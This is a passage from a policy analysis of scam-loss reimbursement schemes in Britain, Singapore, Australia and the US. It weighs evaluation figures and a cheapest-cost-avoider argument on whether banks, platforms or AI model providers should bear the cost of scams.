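Because of the threshold in the Australian proposal, a victim who loses A$2,900 would get everything back, while one who loses A$3,100 might get nothing. The Consumer Action Law Centre (2026) and other consumer groups want automatic refunds to be compulsory and large enough to help victims meaningfully.

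The model provider, the server company and the engagement farm pay nothing in any of these cases. The British and Singaporean schemes leave them out, and the European payment rules are aimed at financial institutions. The Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2025* (2025), a draft list of covered services, had no category for any of the three. The final version refers to an "internet search service" instead of a "search engine", which might help someone argue that it covers a chatbot that searches the web. Even then, the duties would probably apply to the chatbot's search service and not to a scammer's use of the model for translation.

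A company can therefore have duties for one product but not another. Google has to protect users of its search engine from scams, but that doesn't make it responsible for every program built on Gemini. The framework also leaves out dating apps, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework* (2025), so it might not have covered the Chinese studio's apps. The Australian government intends to add more sectors, but hasn't committed to including AI models.

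According to the Treasury, if a bank is the only covered company in breach, it must pay the full A$10,000 and can't reduce that amount by blaming a model provider outside the scheme. This protects the victim, who would otherwise go without the model provider's share. It also means the bank pays for harm that someone else might have prevented.

### Did the British rules reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics estimates that the annual value of authorised payment fraud was 21%, or £73 million, lower in the first year of the scheme than in 2023. Fraud also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million that people sent through Britain's main instant payment system, so the decline wasn't just due to fewer payments.

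The share of losses that firms reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher figure of 88%, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026, because it counts only claims that qualify for reimbursement. About 31% of the 438,300 claims in that period didn't qualify.

Reimbursement rates ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, although some of that difference came from how firms recorded their data. Complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, amounted to about 1% to 2% of claims at most firms, but 4% to 13% at four of them.

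The evaluation doesn't isolate the effect of the rules because they applied to every firm at once, leaving no control group. Fraud might have risen or fallen without the rules. Frontier Economics relies partly on differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments reduced that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least reduced it by no more than 23%, and some didn't reduce it at all.

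We would expect this if the new liability worked, because firms that received more stolen money had more to lose. But firms also tend to improve after an unusually bad year without a new law. Luck probably doesn't explain all of it, since the worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much fraud, relative to their payments, as the best.

Some of the fraud may have moved to payments abroad, where losses rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Nobody knows how much of that rise the rules caused, but the answer greatly affects any estimate of how well they worked.

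| Yearly effect | Amount |
|---|---|
| Observed fall in fraud | +£73 million |
| Assumed fall in scams that victims hadn't yet reported | +£18 million |
| Rise in fraud through payments abroad, if the rules caused all of it | −£39 million |
| Firms' costs for prevention and administration | −£44 million to −£56 million |
| **Net effect** | **−£4 million to +£8 million** |

Without the two uncertain middle rows, the net benefit would be £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics thinks the true benefit is probably positive, since AI and the growth of online payments would have increased fraud without the rules. That assumption is plausible, but nobody could observe what would have happened without them.

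Singapore doesn't seem to have published a comparable evaluation, and Australia's duties haven't started. Australians lost at least A$2.03 billion to scams in 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office. *AFCA's expanded scam powers raise new questions for insurance brokers* (San Jose, 2026) gives a later figure of A$2.18 billion. Companies don't yet have to follow most of Australia's framework, so the increase isn't evidence against it.

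### Who can prevent scams most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, whether or not it is the party most to blame. That party then has a reason to act whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

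Consider a group of scams that would cost victims £1 million. In this invented example, each company can buy one protective measure.

| Company | Cost of the measure | Losses prevented if it acts alone | Cost per pound prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media platform | £30,000 | £600,000 (60%) | 5p |
| Receiving bank | £50,000 | £500,000 (50%) | 10p |
| Model provider | £40,000 | £50,000 (5%) | 80p |

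Each measure is worth its cost if no other company acts. But if the platform acts, losses fall to £400,000, and if the bank then stops half of those, £200,000 remain. The model provider's measure would cost £40,000 and prevent 5% of the remaining losses, or £10,000. It would be cheaper to skip the provider's measure and compensate the remaining victims.

The provider's percentage is low because scammers can easily switch to another model. A provider with no close substitutes might prevent far more than 5%, and a very cheap measure would be worth paying for even if it prevented little.

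Singapore's regulators reasoned similarly. According to The Asian Banker's *MAS and IMDA consult on shared framework against phishing*, they described banks as gatekeepers against the outflow of money and telephone companies as playing a supporting role. Critics of the British scheme think it overlooks companies that could stop scams earlier. Frontier Economics cites figures showing that 69% of fraud cases, and 30% of losses, begin on online platforms. These figures are a good reason to compare what it would cost platforms and banks to stop scams, though a scam isn't necessarily cheapest to stop where it begins.

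Splitting the cost can also weaken each company's incentive to prevent fraud. Suppose the receiving bank could prevent a £10,000 fraud with £6,000 of extra checks. The checks would be worthwhile overall, but under the British rule they would save the bank only £5,000, so it would lose less money by letting the fraud happen.

Giving model providers a fixed share would be even harder, because a bank transfer identifies both payment firms, but nothing in Ella's messages identifies the model that wrote them. The law could instead charge every provider a levy to compensate victims. But if careful and careless providers paid the same levy, neither would save money by catching more scammers.

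Calabresi's argument supports a narrower duty to share information that a provider already has. In Date Bait, the scammers used ChatGPT to write status reports that listed their targets and the amounts they hoped to take. Once an investigator has found such a list, passing the relevant details to a bank or messaging company may cost very little and prevent a large payment.

Australia's framework already has a version of this duty. Covered companies must promptly investigate credible information about a scam and identify customers it may have affected, and rules on sharing such information should take effect by the end of 2027. Extending these duties to model providers would make better use of their knowledge than charging them for every scam. The law would still have to protect honest customers' conversations and avoid penalising providers for investigating.

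### Objections to sharing the cost

Companies that have to pay for fraud losses may block too many honest customers. British banks now delay or question some payments, especially those to cryptocurrency exchanges and foreign accounts. There is no clear evidence so far that people use instant payments less as a result. Australia's draft banking code would make banks assess the risks before blocking something and, where practicable, reverse the block if it was a mistake.

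This problem could be much worse for AI. Suppose a law charged a model provider £5,000 for each scammer it failed to remove. With the detector in the earlier example, only one flagged account in twelve belongs to a criminal, so leaving a flagged account open would cost the provider about £417 on average. The provider wouldn't accept that risk to keep a $20 subscription. Investigating the account for a full day might cost nearly as much, so the provider might ban all twelve customers without investigating.

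Refunds might also make people careless or encourage false claims. British firms rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer hadn't been careful enough, and confirmed false claims made up 0.5% of the value. These low figures are weak evidence against either risk. Firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of caution was hard to apply, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew the scheme existed, so it couldn't have made most people careless.

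Making victims pay part of the loss would leave them some reason to be careful. Britain allows the £100 deduction for this reason, and Australia is considering something similar, according to the Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026). But the risk of losing £100 seems unlikely to stop someone from sending £10,000 to a woman he loves.

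Large companies can absorb the costs more easily. Most British firms' yearly reimbursement costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but one firm's rose by 2.6%. Some smaller firms may deserve part of the burden, since they had allowed unusually large amounts of fraud. Size and risk may be less closely related among model providers. A small company would need detection software and investigators even if it had few criminal customers, while OpenAI could spread the cost over hundreds of millions of users.

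Some suppliers, such as anonymous sellers on Telegram, are also beyond the law's reach, and developers of open-weight models can't see who misuses their models. Making only the companies that regulators can identify pay for scams might push criminals towards other suppliers, as the British rules may have pushed fraud towards foreign accounts.

### Voluntary cooperation in the United States

The United States mostly asks companies to help stop scams. Lawmakers and officials have urged, but not required, technology companies to cut scammers off from American infrastructure, according to DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026). American banks rarely have to repay customers who authorised a payment themselves, and Section 230 protects social media companies from many claims over scams that users post.

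The Associated Press interviewed 58 American scam victims, and only one had recovered any money. Jamaica Gleaner's *Scams in the US are at a record high, yet most victims* (2026) reports that Alice Lin, now 83, sued JPMorgan Chase under a California law against the financial abuse of elderly people after a scammer stole the roughly $720,000 she and her late husband had saved. The bank settled for an undisclosed amount.

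Sascha Meinrath, who said that facilitating scams costs companies nothing, asked "why would I spend a dollar to prevent scamming?"

The companies reply that they already spend money on prevention. The chair of the American Bankers Association said banks devote "time, money and significant resources" to stopping fraud. JPMorgan Chase said its staff had questioned Lin about her transactions and given her written warnings, and called the settlement a business decision. OpenAI and Google cite their own programmes against scammers. The network companies say they can't see what they carry.

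So the cost isn't literally zero. Meinrath's point is stronger if it is about each additional scam, because a company with no liability usually pays nothing extra when another customer loses his savings. It may even earn a little from the scammer's subscription.

British experience partly supports him. Before the new rules, firms that received stolen money generally didn't have to repay the victim. After they became liable for half of the repayment, many strengthened their checks and told Frontier Economics that the liability was an important reason. But members of a voluntary code were already repaying much more than other firms. In 2023, they repaid 68% of their customers' losses, compared with 17% at other firms, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

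Congress is considering more than a dozen bills against scams, including one to create a central complaints website and another to require labels on some AI-generated content. Neither would by itself make a company repay a victim. If Congress copied the British scheme, banks would have a new reason to stop payments to scammers, but a model provider's costs would stay the same.
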